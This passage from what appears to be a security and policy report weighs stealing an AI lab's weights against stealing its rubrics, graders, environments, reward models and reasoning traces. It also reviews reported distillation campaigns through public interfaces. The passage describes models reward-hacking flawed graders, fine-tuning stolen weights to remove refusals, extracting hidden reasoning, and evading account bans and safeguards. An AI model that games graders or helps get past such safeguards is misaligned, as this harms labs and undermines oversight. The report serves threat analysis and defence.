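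### Rubrics and the model that applies them

For general tasks, DeepSeek gave each prompt its own rubric and had a grading model score the answers. For its search agent, it used some questions whose answers an agent had confirmed through several checks, and some ordinary requests for help, for which a grading model scored the responses on several dimensions of quality.

A stolen rubric transfers less well than a stolen verifier, because the score also depends on the model that applies it. With the example rubric for the career prompt, almost any model can check whether the answer has five ideas, but deciding whether the reader could start one of them this week requires some judgement. A rubric for a legal opinion or a mathematical proof may require the grading model to judge whether the argument is sound, which a weak model can't do reliably.

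A simple calculation shows how the grading model's errors weaken the reward. Suppose it judges a yes-or-no criterion correctly with probability $q$, whether or not the answer meets it. An answer that meets the criterion gets the point with probability $q$, and one that doesn't gets it with probability $1-q$. The average difference between their scores is

$$q-(1-q)=2q-1.$$

If the grading model is 95% accurate, the difference is 0.9 of a point. At 70% it is 0.4, and at 50% it is zero, so the policy learns nothing from the rubric. The thief can partly make up for random errors by sampling and grading more answers. Consistent errors are worse, because training will push the policy towards whatever the grading model wrongly rewards.

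If a lab grades with its own best model, a thief who takes only the rubrics and prompts will have to use an open model or rent a commercial one. The grading prompt may then need retuning, because the lab tuned it for a different grader. A detailed rubric makes the thief less dependent on the lab's grader. "Mentions that the two drugs interact" is much easier to check than "gives safe advice", because the specialist who wrote the criterion has already made the hard part of the judgement. Rubrics full of specific facts are therefore probably the most useful to steal.

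A weak base model limits the thief less with rubrics than with pass-or-fail tests. An answer that meets two criteria out of ten still scores better than one that meets none, so GRPO has a difference in scores to train on even when no answer is good. Partial credit doesn't remove the problem entirely, because the weak model may never meet the most valuable criteria.

### Graders that a model can fool

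Barber and Denain's interviewees consistently named resistance to reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score without doing the task, as the most important quality of an environment. Vendors rarely get this right at first and have to revise their graders many times. A thief who steals an environment gets those corrections with it, while someone building a cheap imitation would have to revise its graders in the same way. This part of a software environment's value may be the hardest to infer from its price.

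Remaining flaws can harm both the thief and the lab. Someone with a copy of a lab's hidden tests can study them and train a model to score well without the underlying skill. If the lab also uses those tests to compare models, the scores become unreliable for any model that might have trained on them. The lab would then have to write new tests.

A model trained on the stolen tasks can learn to exploit the same flaws even if the thief doesn't intend it. *Checking the Checkers* reports that this depends partly on the model, since one too weak to produce the behaviour that fools a grader can't learn to exploit it. Llama 3.1 8B resisted reward hacking even after researchers had primed it to cheat, while Qwen models of similar size did not resist it. A weak base model may therefore start exploiting a flaw only as it improves during training. The lab can correct the grader when that happens, but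 the thief may not notice until the model fails at real work.

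## How does stealing all of these compare with stealing the final weights?

The final weights are a finished model, which a thief with suitable computers can run within days. A thief who steals every other post-training asset still needs a base model, processors and weeks or months of training to produce a finished model.

The weights can also replace many of the other assets. The thief can sample full reasoning traces from the stolen model, including the reasoning that paying users see only in summary. The stolen model can also grade answers against a rubric, pick the better of two answers to make preference data, and write new tasks with tests. Generating 800,000 traces averaging 6,100 tokens would take about 4.9 billion tokens. RAND (2024), in a report on protecting model weights, put the cost of running a large language model at under half a cent per thousand tokens, so the traces would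 cost at most about $24,000.

The reverse doesn't work, because the other assets contain little of what the lab's own model learned in pre-training. Adding knowledge takes far more text. *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026), a report on an open model from the chip company NVIDIA, describes a test in which NVIDIA trained a smaller, unfinished model on another 100 billion tokens, including new sets of legal documents and questions. The model's average score on LegalBench rose from 64.6 to 74.7. A thief whose base model is weak in law would have to find such text elsewhere.

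### Training another model with the stolen one

A thief with the weights might still want to train a second model, perhaps a smaller one that costs less to run. One way is to fine-tune it on sampled traces. Another is on-policy distillation, in which the student writes its own answers and the teacher (here the stolen model) scores every token. If $s_t$ is the prompt and the text so far, the score for the next token $y_t$ is

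$$A_t=\log\pi_T(y_t|s_t)-\log\pi_\theta(y_t|s_t),$$

where $\pi_T$ is the teacher and $\pi_\theta$ the student. Suppose the student forgets the overlap in the maths prompt and writes "33 + 19 = 52". It gave the equals sign a probability of 60% at that point. The teacher would nearly always subtract 6 first, and gives the equals sign 1%. That token scores about −4.1, while the correct tokens before it score close to zero. A verifier would give the whole answer a single 0.

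The sum of these scores over an answer, averaged over the student's own answers, equals the negative of the KL divergence of the student from the teacher. Training therefore pushes the student towards an exact copy of the teacher. The thief needs prompts but no verifier, rubric or reference answers. LMSYS's *OPD Support in Miles* (2026), a post about training software, describes a small example that used no task-specific reward. On one machine with eight processors, a Qwen model with 35 billion parameters learned a teacher's habit of reasoning more briefly while maintaining its performance.

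The method is also cheap. Hugging Face's *Distillation in 2026 (so far)* (2026) cites Alibaba's report on Qwen 3, in which the method took roughly a tenth of the GPU hours of reinforcement learning and gave better results. *On-Policy Distillation*, by the American AI company Thinking Machines, describes a replication that matched reinforcement learning on reasoning tests at a fraction of the cost. Maginative's *Thinking Machines Claims 30x Cost Cut for Training AI Models* gives 1,800 GPU hours, against 17,920 for reinforcement learning, though these may be Alibaba's numbers rather than Thinking Machines' own. At $2 an hour, that is $3,600 against about $36,000.

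NVIDIA's results show where the method fails. For Nemotron 3 Ultra, which has 550 billion parameters, 55 billion of them active per token, the company trained more than ten specialist teachers and distilled them into one student. In some runs, NVIDIA first warmed up the student with a short round of fine-tuning on the kind of data the teacher had trained on.

| Test | Student before | Distilled without warm-up | Distilled with warm-up | Teacher |
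|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPVal (office work) | 28.9 | 35.3 | 46.7 | 49.5 |
| BrowseComp (web research) | 31.0 | 33.0 | 44.4 | 51.0 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 25.6 | 26.3 | 26.7 | 32.1 |

The student closed 86% of the gap on office work and 67% on web research with the warm-up, but only 31% and 10% without it. On Humanity's Last Exam, distillation closed only 17% of the gap even with the warm-up. That teacher had learned from a large set of traces written by another model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, and the student had never seen them. NVIDIA explains that the student rarely wrote the kind of reasoning in which the teacher was better, so it could learn little from the teacher's scores.

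A thief with a weak student would therefore do best to train it first on sampled traces and then use on-policy distillation. The thief's student would probably also gain less than NVIDIA's did, because NVIDIA's teachers and student came from the same base model. If the thief's model and the stolen model split text into different tokens, their probabilities can't be compared without extra work.

Token probabilities can also improve a base model. *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) describes how NVIDIA continued pre-training two smaller models for a trillion tokens each, with a larger base model as teacher. The smaller of the two was trained to match the teacher's probabilities for its 128 most likely next tokens. The larger, Nemotron 3.5 Super, has 12 billion active parameters. Training takes about six operations per parameter per token, and running a model takes about two, according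 to a rule of thumb in *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025). If a processor sustains 400 trillion operations a second (an assumption), distilling Super from the 55-billion-parameter teacher would take about 126,000 GPU hours and cost $250,000. This might be the most thorough use of stolen weights, since it could pass on knowledge as well as behaviour. However, NVIDIA's teachers were base models, and nobody has published the same experiment with a finished assistant.

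### The reward inside the weights

A thief with the weights may not need a separate reward model. The algebra behind DPO shows that comparing the finished model with its reference model gives an implicit reward, $\beta\log(\pi^*/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$, which is enough to rank the answers to a prompt. In the earlier example, the reference model gave the good answer 20% of the time, and training with $\beta=0.5$ raised this to 65%. The implicit reward is $0.5\log(0.65/0.20)=0.59$ for the good answer and $0.5\log(0.35/0.80)=-0.41$ for the bad one. The difference is 1, the same as in the original rewards.

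The calculation needs the right reference model. If the thief substitutes a public base model that gives the good answer 40% of the time, the difference between the two rewards shrinks to 0.51. With a substitute that gives the good answer 70% of the time, the difference becomes −0.12, and the implicit reward ranks the bad answer first. An unrelated base model also differs from the lab's in vocabulary, style and knowledge, and the log-ratio mixes these differences with the lab's judgements. So the thief may need the lab's own base model, or a copy saved partway through post-training, as well as the final weights.

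Even with the right reference, the formula assumes that training reached the best policy for one reward with one KL penalty. A real model goes through several stages with different objectives. Comparing the finished model with the base recovers a blend of all of them, including formatting habits learned from imitation. Comparing it with the model saved just before reinforcement learning isolates that last stage. If the lab dropped the KL term, as Ettinger and colleagues did for Olmo 3, the ratio no longer gives the reward exactly, though it may still rank answers usefully. Not knowing $\beta$ matters less, because $\beta$ only rescales the reward.

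For plain on-policy distillation, the reference model drops out. *Learning beyond Teacher* (2026) treats the method as reinforcement learning on the implicit reward and adds a factor $\lambda$ that scales that reward. If the same reference model appears in the reward and in the KL penalty, the solution derived earlier becomes

$$\pi(y|x)\ \propto\ \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y|x)\left(\frac{\pi_T(y|x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y|x)}\right)^{\lambda}.$$

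At $\lambda=1$, the reference cancels and the student copies the teacher. Above 1, the student goes further in the direction that training took the teacher. In the example, $\lambda=1.5$ would lift the good answer from the teacher's 65% to 83%. In the paper's experiments on maths and code, values above 1 improved distillation, and one student built from several teachers of its own size beat all of them. When the student was weaker than its teacher, results improved further when the reference was the teacher's model from before reinforcement learning. A lab has no reason to deploy that earlier model, so a thief would have to steal it separately. The paper leaves open whether the method works across model families, as most thieves would need it to.

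### What the weights leave out

A finished model doesn't contain the tasks that trained it or the programs that checked its work, and even one training environment can take a lot of effort to build. *Nemotron 3 Ultra* reports that NVIDIA's coding agent could cheat by reading the official bug fix in the project's later history, so the team deleted that history from each task and then blocked every command that could fetch it from the internet. A thief with only the weights could have the stolen model build similar coding tasks, but would have to find such loopholes again by watching models exploit them.

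The weights also don't record which experiments failed. NVIDIA tried training the student on the teacher's probabilities for many possible next tokens, and on some agent tests this did worse than scoring only the tokens the student had written. Sampling several answers per prompt during distillation brought no benefit. A competitor with the weights but not the lab's notes might spend weeks repeating both experiments.

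The final weights also don't include the process for finding the next model's weak points. *Motif 3* (2026), a report from the company Motif Technologies, describes training a preliminary model, looking for the decisions it got wrong, and writing new examples to target them. The team then discarded that model and started again from the base model with the improved data.

Some of the product's performance comes from the software around the model. NVIDIA raised Nemotron 3.5 Super's score on Terminal-Bench, a test of command-line tasks, from 62.7% to 71.9% by running several attempts in parallel and having the model check its own work. A thief who runs stolen weights without such software could fall well short of the lab's results, though public software can do much of what that software does.

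### Immediate use or the capacity to build

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues write that stolen weights give a thief capability they can use immediately, while a stolen technique can improve many later models. They consider a technique more valuable in some respects than any single model, because it amounts to the capacity to build frontier AI. They imagine a thief who had obtained the method of training on human preferences before anyone published it. The thief would have had no model to run, but could have improved every model they trained from then on.

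They cover techniques and design knowledge, and their definition excludes both weights and raw datasets. Many post-training assets therefore fall somewhere between techniques and weights. A verifier or an environment can train one model after another, much as a technique can. A file of reasoning traces is more like a copy of one model's behaviour. A reward model is useful beyond its first model only until a new policy learns to exploit its errors. As NVIDIA's policies became more capable, they increasingly found weaknesses in smaller reward models, so the company built a new one from Ultra itself.

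Brass-Gershovich and colleagues add that a technique is worth little to someone without the computing power, data and engineers to use it. The same is true of environments. The value of stolen weights depends much less on the thief's skills, so more thieves could do harm with them.

RAND's 2024 report argues that the weights are the most valuable target because they combine everything that went into the model, including computing that reportedly cost $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. To use them, a thief needs only enough computing to run the model and knowledge of its architecture, some of which the weights may reveal. Sella Nevo, who directs the RAND centre behind the report, pointed out in an interview that a thief running the model privately escapes the lab's monitoring and can remove its trained refusals by fine-tuning (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024,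 *Sella Nevo on who's trying to steal frontier AI models*).

Nevo said that how long a stolen model stays valuable depends on the thief's purpose. In economic or strategic competition, its value fades over time, though he thought a theft could still put a country years ahead of where it would have been. A model that can do a specific kind of harm remains useful to someone who wants to do that harm, even after better models appear.

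*Why Steal Model Weights?*, a short and admittedly hasty blog post by Banerjee, gives a more sceptical view of the weights' commercial value. A government might pay over $100 million for a stolen model, but much less if free models are only a couple of months behind. The weights reveal the architecture but little else about how the lab made the model. Banerjee sees more value in stealing an unreleased model that speeds up AI research, because the thief could use it to catch up. This weakens the case for also stealing the reward models, verifiers and preference data, since a stolen model that is good enough at research could help rebuild them.

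Banerjee also notes that anyone able to take the weights has probably taken many of the lab's other secrets. That thief would have both the working model and the means to improve on it. The comparison matters mostly for thieves who get only one or the other, and for labs deciding what to protect first.

### When developers publish everything

Tulu 3, Olmo 3 and NVIDIA's Nemotron models are the nearest thing to a test of what a thief could do with all the assets other than the final weights, because their developers released most of those assets. With Nemotron 3 Ultra, NVIDIA released the base model, the finished model, the reward model, post-training data, environments and the recipe. The training software was already free. *NVIDIA Nemotron 3* (2025) announced its release under a licence that allows commercial use, and *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) describes the accompanying collection of environments.

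These releases are easier to use than stolen files would be, because the developers documented them for outsiders. They also improve free models without giving anyone an exclusive advantage, since everyone has them.

The clearest evidence on how much the base model matters comes from Nemotron 3.5 Super. NVIDIA gave two versions of its base model identical supervised fine-tuning. One had gone through an extra 65 billion tokens of mid-training on software projects, their histories and recorded sessions of coding agents. The extra training raised the score on SWE-bench Verified, run with OpenAI's Codex software, from 48.4% to 61.8%, and the score on DeepSWE, a harder set of software tasks, from 6.4% to 10.4%. A thief who copied a lab's fine-tuning data exactly could still score this much lower by starting from a base model without similar mid-training.

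The same was true in earlier cases. Ye and colleagues' 817 examples helped a newer Qwen base model far more than an older one, and Olmo 3's preference data at first made Liu and colleagues' model worse.

A whole sequence of post-training steps does seem to transfer from one company to another. Motif 3's developers started with their own 314-billion-parameter base model. They fine-tuned it, trained six specialist teachers with reinforcement learning and a seventh by fine-tuning, and merged the teachers by on-policy distillation, much as NVIDIA had done for Ultra. They report results competitive with leading open models. However, they made their own targeted training data, so this is evidence more about copying a method than copying files.

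Recipes also change quickly. In late 2025 NVIDIA trained Nemotron 3 Nano in all its environments at once. *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026), from April, describes moving software engineering into a separate stage because those tasks ran slowly. By June, NVIDIA had substantially redesigned the process again for Ultra and added the specialist teachers. But it kept some of the data, including 45,000 safety examples and a set of recorded web searches from Super, so in this family at least, files stayed useful after the recipe changed.

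Publishing so much of the training process has evidently not been enough to bring open models level with closed ones on agent tasks, though the closed labs may owe their lead as much to better base models as to better post-training. On DeepSeek's synthetic agent tasks in late 2025, the company's open V3.2-Exp did far worse than the three closed models tested alongside it. *Tulu 3* describes earlier open recipes as strong in chat but behind in maths and in following exact instructions, and claims to have closed the gap with closed recipes. That claim is about post-training methods in 2024, when labs relied much less on reinforcement learning. *Nemotron 3 Ultra* compares its model only with six other open models. Ultra scored 70.7 on SWE-bench Verified, below all six, which scored between 73.5 and 76.2, but it had the best score for not making up answers when it lacked the knowledge.

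Two other results suggest what a thief might gain by using a lab's assets on a large, modern base model. The first comes from the reasoning specialist that NVIDIA trained as a teacher for Ultra. NVIDIA started with the Ultra student, fine-tuned it on 40 billion tokens, mostly problems with solutions written by DeepSeek models, and then used reinforcement learning.

| Test | Before | After | DeepSeek V4 Pro (High) |
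|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA (graduate science) | 85.0 | 88.5 | 89.1 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 25.6 | 32.1 | 34.5 |
| Apex Shortlist (hard competition maths) | 68.9 | 85.4 | 85.5 |
| LiveCodeBench v6 (programming) | 87.4 | 90.0 | 89.8 |

The specialist closed 73% of the gap on Humanity's Last Exam and essentially all of it on the maths test, so it is possible to close most of a gap at this scale when the base is already close. After learning from the specialist and the other teachers, Ultra scored only 26.7 on Humanity's Last Exam and 74.9 on Apex Shortlist, which shows that matching a rival in one area is easier than combining the gains in one model.

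*What RL on Expert-Built Tasks Teaches Nemotron 3.5 Super* (2026) covers the other case, in which a strong open model trains on task sets built by experts, one set at a time. Training on software tasks raised its score on SWE-bench Pro V2 from 86.9% to 92.1%, which removed 40% of its remaining failures. On AutomationBench, an office benchmark, the model never opened the inbox or the Slack messages in 74.3% of tasks before training on tool use, and in 41.2% afterwards. Training on questions about PDF documents also added 8 points on AutomationBench, even though those questions involved none of the benchmark's tools. Stolen environments could therefore still help a thief whose starting model has already had thorough post-training.

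### The assets side by side

The shelf lives in this table are estimates, based on how each asset loses its value.

| Asset | Immediate use | Still needed | Shelf life | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final weights | Run the model, sample traces, grade answers | Processors, the architecture, software for tools | Until free models catch up; longer for misuse | Strong for running it, moderate for distillation |
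| Reasoning traces | Fine-tune a base model | A base with the relevant knowledge | Until free models solve the same problems | Strong for maths and science, weak for long tasks |
| Preference data | Run DPO or train a reward model | A fine-tuned model and good settings | Short for pairs tied to one model's mistakes | Moderate; none for specialists' judgements |
| Reward model | Rank and filter answers | Prompts, and a related base for reinforcement learning | Short, because new policies find its errors | Moderate, from small models |
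| Verifiers and environments | Test a model | Engineers, much computing, a base that sometimes succeeds | Until models pass most of the tasks | Moderate for maths and code, weak for large replicas |
| Rubrics | Grade answers | A capable grading model | Possibly years, where professional standards change slowly | Weak |

### Two thieves and their costs

Suppose two thieves break into the same lab on the same day. One takes only the final weights. The other takes every post-training asset and downloads a current open-weight base model the size of Nemotron 3 Ultra. The costs below use the report's usual $2 per GPU hour, which is low for the newest processors, and the following assumptions:

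- **Running the model.** Each thief generates 100 billion tokens in the first year, at RAND's 2024 upper estimate of half a cent per thousand.
- **Fine-tuning.** The thief with the assets trains on 70 billion tokens, about as many as NVIDIA used for Ultra. At 400 trillion operations a second, this takes about 16,000 GPU hours.
- **Reinforcement learning.** The low figure is the estimate of 270,000 GPU hours for DeepSeek-V3.2's post-training. The high figure applies Mechanize's estimate of $2,400 per task to 10,000 tasks.
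- **Staff.** An engineer costs $30,000 a month. The thief with the weights needs two for two months, and the thief with the assets needs ten.

| | Final weights | All other assets and an open base |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | $0 | $32,000 |
| Reinforcement learning | $0 | $540,000 to $24 million |
| Staff | $120,000 | $600,000 |
| Running the model for a year | $500,000 | $500,000 |
| Total | About $620,000 | About $1.7 million to $25 million |
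| Time until useful | Days | About two months |

Few groups able to rob a major lab would lack the money, but scale and skill are harder to get. To finish the most expensive version in two months, the thief would have to keep more than 8,000 processors running. NVIDIA, which at times used over 3,000 processors, had constant breakdowns during reinforcement learning. Of the software failures, 56% occurred in generating answers and another 36% in the tools and isolated test machines.

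What each thief gains also depends on how far open-weight models lag behind the frontier, because a thief could always use the best free model instead. Banerjee's "couple of months" is a supposition, and the lag may well be longer for agent work than for maths, so the next table uses three values. It assumes that open models advance at a steady pace, so that with a six-month lag they match the stolen model six months after the theft, and that the thief with the assets takes two months to train and closes half the gap between the open base and the lab's model. The figures show each thief's lead over the best free model at the end of those two months.

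| Open-weight lag | Lead with the weights | Lead with the other assets |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 1 month | Half a month behind |
| 6 months | 4 months | 1 month |
| 12 months | 10 months | 4 months |

In every row, the thief who steals the weights ends up further ahead than the thief who steals the assets. When the lag is short, the thief with the assets would have done better to wait for the next free model. If that thief closed 80% of the gap, their position would improve to 0.4, 2.8 and 7.6 months ahead, still behind the thief with the weights.

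The balance could change once free models catch up with the stolen one. The stolen model would then be worth little except for misuse, while a thief with the assets could train the newest open base model on the same tasks. Whether that puts the thief ahead again depends on how many of the tasks the new base still fails. The gains from expert-built tasks on Nemotron 3.5 Super suggest that good environments can stay useful even for a strong model. Nobody has published a test of how long one lab's collection keeps helping to train successive models.

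## Could an attacker get the same things without a break-in?

Stealing an asset makes sense only if an attacker couldn't more easily download, buy or copy something equally good. Many post-training assets have good alternatives. Developers release some for free, vendors sell others, and anyone with an account can ask a frontier model to grade answers or write practice tasks. American AI companies accuse several Chinese competitors of using such accounts on a huge scale, against the providers' terms.

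### What an attacker can download or buy

Anyone can lawfully download Olmo 3's preference pairs, Skywork's reward model, and the reward model and environments that NVIDIA released with Nemotron 3 Ultra. For chat, contest maths and short programs, stolen preference data would help an attacker only if it were better than this free material. The Tulu results suggest that it often wouldn't be, since pairs from two small free models improved Tulu about as much as pairs graded by GPT-4o. Free material is much scarcer in fields where labs pay specialists, such as medicine and law.

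But a rival can often hire the same specialists, since labs recruit many of them through companies such as Mercor, which has itself had a breach. A doctor who wrote rubrics for one lab can write new ones for another, although a confidentiality agreement would normally forbid her to hand over the old ones. The rival would get the same medical knowledge but would have to tune its own grading model to apply it.

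Vendors also sell software environments to several labs at once. If a lab pays $300,000 for an exclusive replica of an office product, a vendor might sell a rival a non-exclusive one of similar quality for $60,000 to $75,000, because exclusivity multiplies the price by four or five. A rival that steals a non-exclusive environment mainly saves money, but it can't buy the tasks in an exclusive one. Criminals, and companies that American vendors refuse to deal with, may not be able to buy either kind.

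### Anthropic's account of copying through its own service

An attacker can also use a closed model's public service to generate answers to train another model on, or to grade that model's outputs. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) accuses three Chinese laboratories of doing this with Claude. Anthropic counted over 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It doesn't sell Claude in China, and says the laboratories got access through resellers.

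| Laboratory | Exchanges | What the laboratory wanted, according to Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning on varied tasks; grading against rubrics; censorship-safe answers to politically sensitive questions |
| Moonshot AI, maker of the Kimi models | Over 3.4 million | Agentic reasoning and tool use; coding and data analysis; computer-use agents; computer vision |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Agentic coding; using and coordinating tools |

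DeepSeek's campaign accounted for less than 1% of the exchanges, but it is the closest parallel to stealing a reward model. Anthropic says DeepSeek sent Claude rubric-based grading tasks, which made Claude function as a reward model for reinforcement learning. DeepSeek also had Claude write step-by-step reasoning for finished answers, which would serve as training data.

If DeepSeek had used all 150,000 exchanges to grade answers, with eight attempts per prompt, it could have covered about 19,000 prompts once, close to the 21,000 or so that Olmo 3's reinforcement learning used for general chat. That many graded prompts would be enough for a modest experiment but not for a long training run at a frontier lab. DeepSeek could have got more out of the scores by training its own reward model on them, as Gao and colleagues did with 90,000 machine-labelled pairs.

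Moonshot later turned to extracting and reconstructing Claude's reasoning traces. Anthropic noticed MiniMax's campaign while MiniMax was still training the model the campaign was meant for. When Anthropic released a new Claude model, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

Anthropic made these attributions itself and says it has high confidence in them, based on IP addresses, request metadata, shared infrastructure and, in some cases, confirmation from other companies. It traced some accounts to specific DeepSeek researchers and matched others to the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff.

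Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) describes much larger campaigns and names seven Chinese laboratories. It attributes over 151 million exchanges between May and July to Alibaba and says they helped train three versions of Qwen. It also attributes over 23 million to Moonshot in the same months, and over 12.1 million to DeepSeek in 14 days of July.

Some of the laboratories reportedly used Claude to produce assets other than traces. Zhipu, which makes the GLM models, had it judge answers, filter training data, and write tasks with solutions and tests. Xiaomi used it to judge answers and to rebuild software environments from records of its own users' coding sessions. Alibaba used it to help develop reinforcement learning environments. SenseTime bought records of other people's conversations with Claude from data vendors.

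### Replies and doubts

Anthropic's two accounts include totals and descriptions but no logs that outsiders could check. Anthropic also competes with these laboratories, and in the February post it uses the campaigns to argue for restricting chip exports to China.

The Chinese Embassy in Washington denied the accusations and said that Beijing "attaches great importance to the protection of intellectual property rights," TechRadar reports. Moonshot's fullest reply concerns Kimi K3, a very large open-weight model that it released in July. Its head of business, Huang Zhenxin, rejected rumours that Moonshot had distilled K3 from Claude, according to 聯合新聞網's *Kimi K3遭控蒸餾Claude 月之暗面：性能源自三大自研技術*. He credited K3's performance to three techniques that Moonshot developed: a new training optimiser, a more efficient way to process long texts, and a better way to pass information between the model's layers.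 But K3 could have benefited from both these techniques and distillation, so his explanation doesn't rule out distillation.

The White House's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's Fable model to build K3. *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) reports that researchers responded by pointing to the lack of evidence. The Decoder's *Just like Deepseek, China's Kimi K3 is forcing Western AI labs* quotes Michiel Bakker, a researcher at MIT and Google DeepMind, who wrote that K3's results "seem impossible to explain through distillation alone".

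However, Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at Redwood Research, found that K3 called itself Claude in a significant share of its answers, according to The Insider's *Белый дом обвинил китайских создателей самой мощной открытой ИИ-модели Kimi K3*. A model could also pick up this habit from Claude's answers on the public web, so the finding is weak evidence of a deliberate campaign.

Other critics accused Anthropic of hypocrisy. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic claims 3 Chinese companies ripped it off, using its AI tools*, recalls that Anthropic paid $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit by authors who accused it of downloading their books from pirate libraries. This is a fair point about who is entitled to complain, but it doesn't affect whether the campaigns took place.

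How much the campaigns improved the copying models matters more here, but nobody outside the laboratories knows. Wildeford and Bearman, in *China Is Reverse-Engineering America’s Best AI Models*, call for sanctions against the laboratories but concede that the size of the gain is unclear and disputed. Another model's outputs can interact unpredictably with a developer's existing training and don't always produce a better model. Anthropic says it found significant gains in its own research from fewer exchanges than these campaigns collected, but it gives no figures.

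The NSA, an American intelligence agency, reported similar attempts in a September advisory issued with the FBI and the cybersecurity agency CISA. The advisory names six Chinese companies as running distillation campaigns and dates DeepSeek's activity to at least late 2024, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks*. The agencies may have relied partly on the American companies' own records.

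OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*, from 30 September, describes a July campaign to extract the hidden reasoning of the company's models. According to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says actors linked to China-based Moonshot AI spearheaded a campaign*, OpenAI counted 16,000 requests from over 4,000 users and said that people associated with Moonshot were at the core of the campaign. OpenAI wasn't sure that everyone involved belonged to one group, and it didn't say how many attempts succeeded. It had already made similar claims about DeepSeek to a House of Representatives committee, as Just Security notes.

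### Hidden reasoning

*Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs* (Panfilov, Schmotz and colleagues, August 2026) showed that outsiders could recover the hidden reasoning of models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google through the companies' public interfaces. The researchers warned the companies before publishing, and the same attacks then stopped working.

An Anthropic spokesperson said the company had begun building short-term mitigations, according to The Indian Express' *Can an AI model's 'reasoning' be extracted?*. OpenAI strengthened its protections across users, organisations and model families, and added checks that hold back output that might expose hidden reasoning. Tom's Hardware reports that OpenAI expects further attempts to become more sophisticated.

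While the weakness lasted, a stolen file of traces was less valuable than it seemed, because a determined customer could have collected similar traces without a break-in. The fixes probably made a lab's stored traces more valuable to a thief.

Panfilov and colleagues also looked for signs that open models had learned from this hidden reasoning. They gave Kimi K3 the first 1% of Claude Opus 4.8's reasoning on 30 hard questions, let it finish by itself, and measured how much the wording of its answer overlapped with Opus's. For comparison, they did the same with Inkling, an open model from Thinking Machines.

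| Model and questions | Overlap with Opus, own reasoning | Overlap with Opus, after its opening words |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3, science and maths | 0.160 | 0.305 |
| Kimi K3, other subjects | 0.203 | 0.289 |
| Inkling, science and maths | 0.205 | 0.217 |
| Inkling, other subjects | 0.239 | 0.241 |

To test whether K3 simply imitates any style it is given, Panfilov and colleagues gave it the opening of Inkling's reasoning instead. Its answers didn't move significantly towards Inkling's. In other tests, a short piece of Opus's reasoning also shifted Zhipu's GLM-5.2 towards Opus's reasoning style. K3 and GLM-5.2 were much better at predicting Opus's text than Inkling or DeepSeek-V4-Flash.

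Panfilov and colleagues call these results "suggestive but inconclusive" and say the results can't establish distillation. The question set was small, and the recovered traces may contain errors. K3 could also have learned Opus's style from transcripts that other people had published. Joachim Schaeffer, one of the researchers, also said "there's no proof" in an interview for The Stack's *Might Chinese labs have uncovered this reasoning-block decryption method first?*, though he found the results consistent with distillation.

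### What a rented grader leaves out

A developer who rents a frontier model as a grader gets a score for each answer and, on request, a short explanation. The grader may be as useful as a stolen general-purpose reward model, and it can score answers from any base model.

The customer still has to supply the tasks. A rented model can write new ones, as Zhipu reportedly had Claude do, but somebody has to find out which are broken, too easy or impossible.

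A rented grader also lacks the lab's calibration against experts' scores, so it may be less accurate. As before, a grader that judges a yes-or-no criterion correctly with probability $q$ separates good answers from bad ones by $2q-1$ on average. The variance of each score is $q(1-q)$, so the number of independent gradings it takes to tell two such answers apart with a given confidence is proportional to

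$$n \propto \frac{q(1-q)}{(2q-1)^2}.$$

This ratio is 0.059 for a grader that is right 95% of the time and 0.444 for one that is right 80% of the time, so the less accurate grader needs about 7.6 times as many gradings. The extra gradings help only if its errors are random.

The customer also doesn't get the lab's record of known failures, which includes answers that fooled an earlier grader, tasks with loopholes, and the corrections that closed them. This record may be worth more to a thief than the grader itself, since anyone can rent a good grader.

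### Price, limits and detection

Grading short answers is cheap. A million output tokens from Fable cost $50, according to Exame's *Anthropic acusa modelos chineses de usar o Claude sem autorização* (2026). If each judgement takes 500 tokens, a grade costs 2.5 cents, plus the cost of reading the answer. Labelling 200,000 preference pairs, the size of Olmo 3's reasoning set, would cost about $5,000, and grading eight attempts at each of 21,000 chat prompts would cost $4,200. Grading an agent would cost much more, because the grader might have to read a record of several hours' work.

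Collecting traces is worse value. At the same price, 800,000 responses averaging 6,100 tokens would cost about $244,000, ten times the estimate for sampling them from stolen weights. The customer would also pay for hidden reasoning but see only a summary of it.

Rate limits matter more than price to anyone training a model. One pass over those 21,000 prompts needs 168,000 grades. At Alibaba's reported peak of nearly 3 million exchanges a day, this would take under an hour and a half. A customer limited to 10,000 requests a day would need 17 days.

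Providers also close accounts. Anthropic blocked 11.4 million in the first half of 2026 for all kinds of reasons, according to Xataka's *Anthropic ha pillado a China copiando Claude*. Just Security reports that in the February campaigns, new accounts replaced the closed ones within hours. Such interruptions only slow down someone who is collecting traces or labelling pairs, but they are more serious for someone who needs a grader at every step of reinforcement learning, because training has to stop until access is restored.

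Using a competitor's model also reveals the customer's plans to that competitor. Anthropic could compare the timing of MiniMax's requests with MiniMax's public product plans, and it saw which skills each lab wanted to improve. A thief can run a stolen reward model offline for as long as it is useful, without the lab that built it seeing the prompts or the answers.

Safeguards can lead someone who is copying a model to switch to a less protected one. Anthropic says Zhipu gave up trying to copy Fable's cybersecurity skills and switched to the older Opus 4.6 and another American lab's model, because its staff thought those models had weaker safeguards. If every provider had strong safeguards, copying through public interfaces would be harder and theft would be relatively more attractive.

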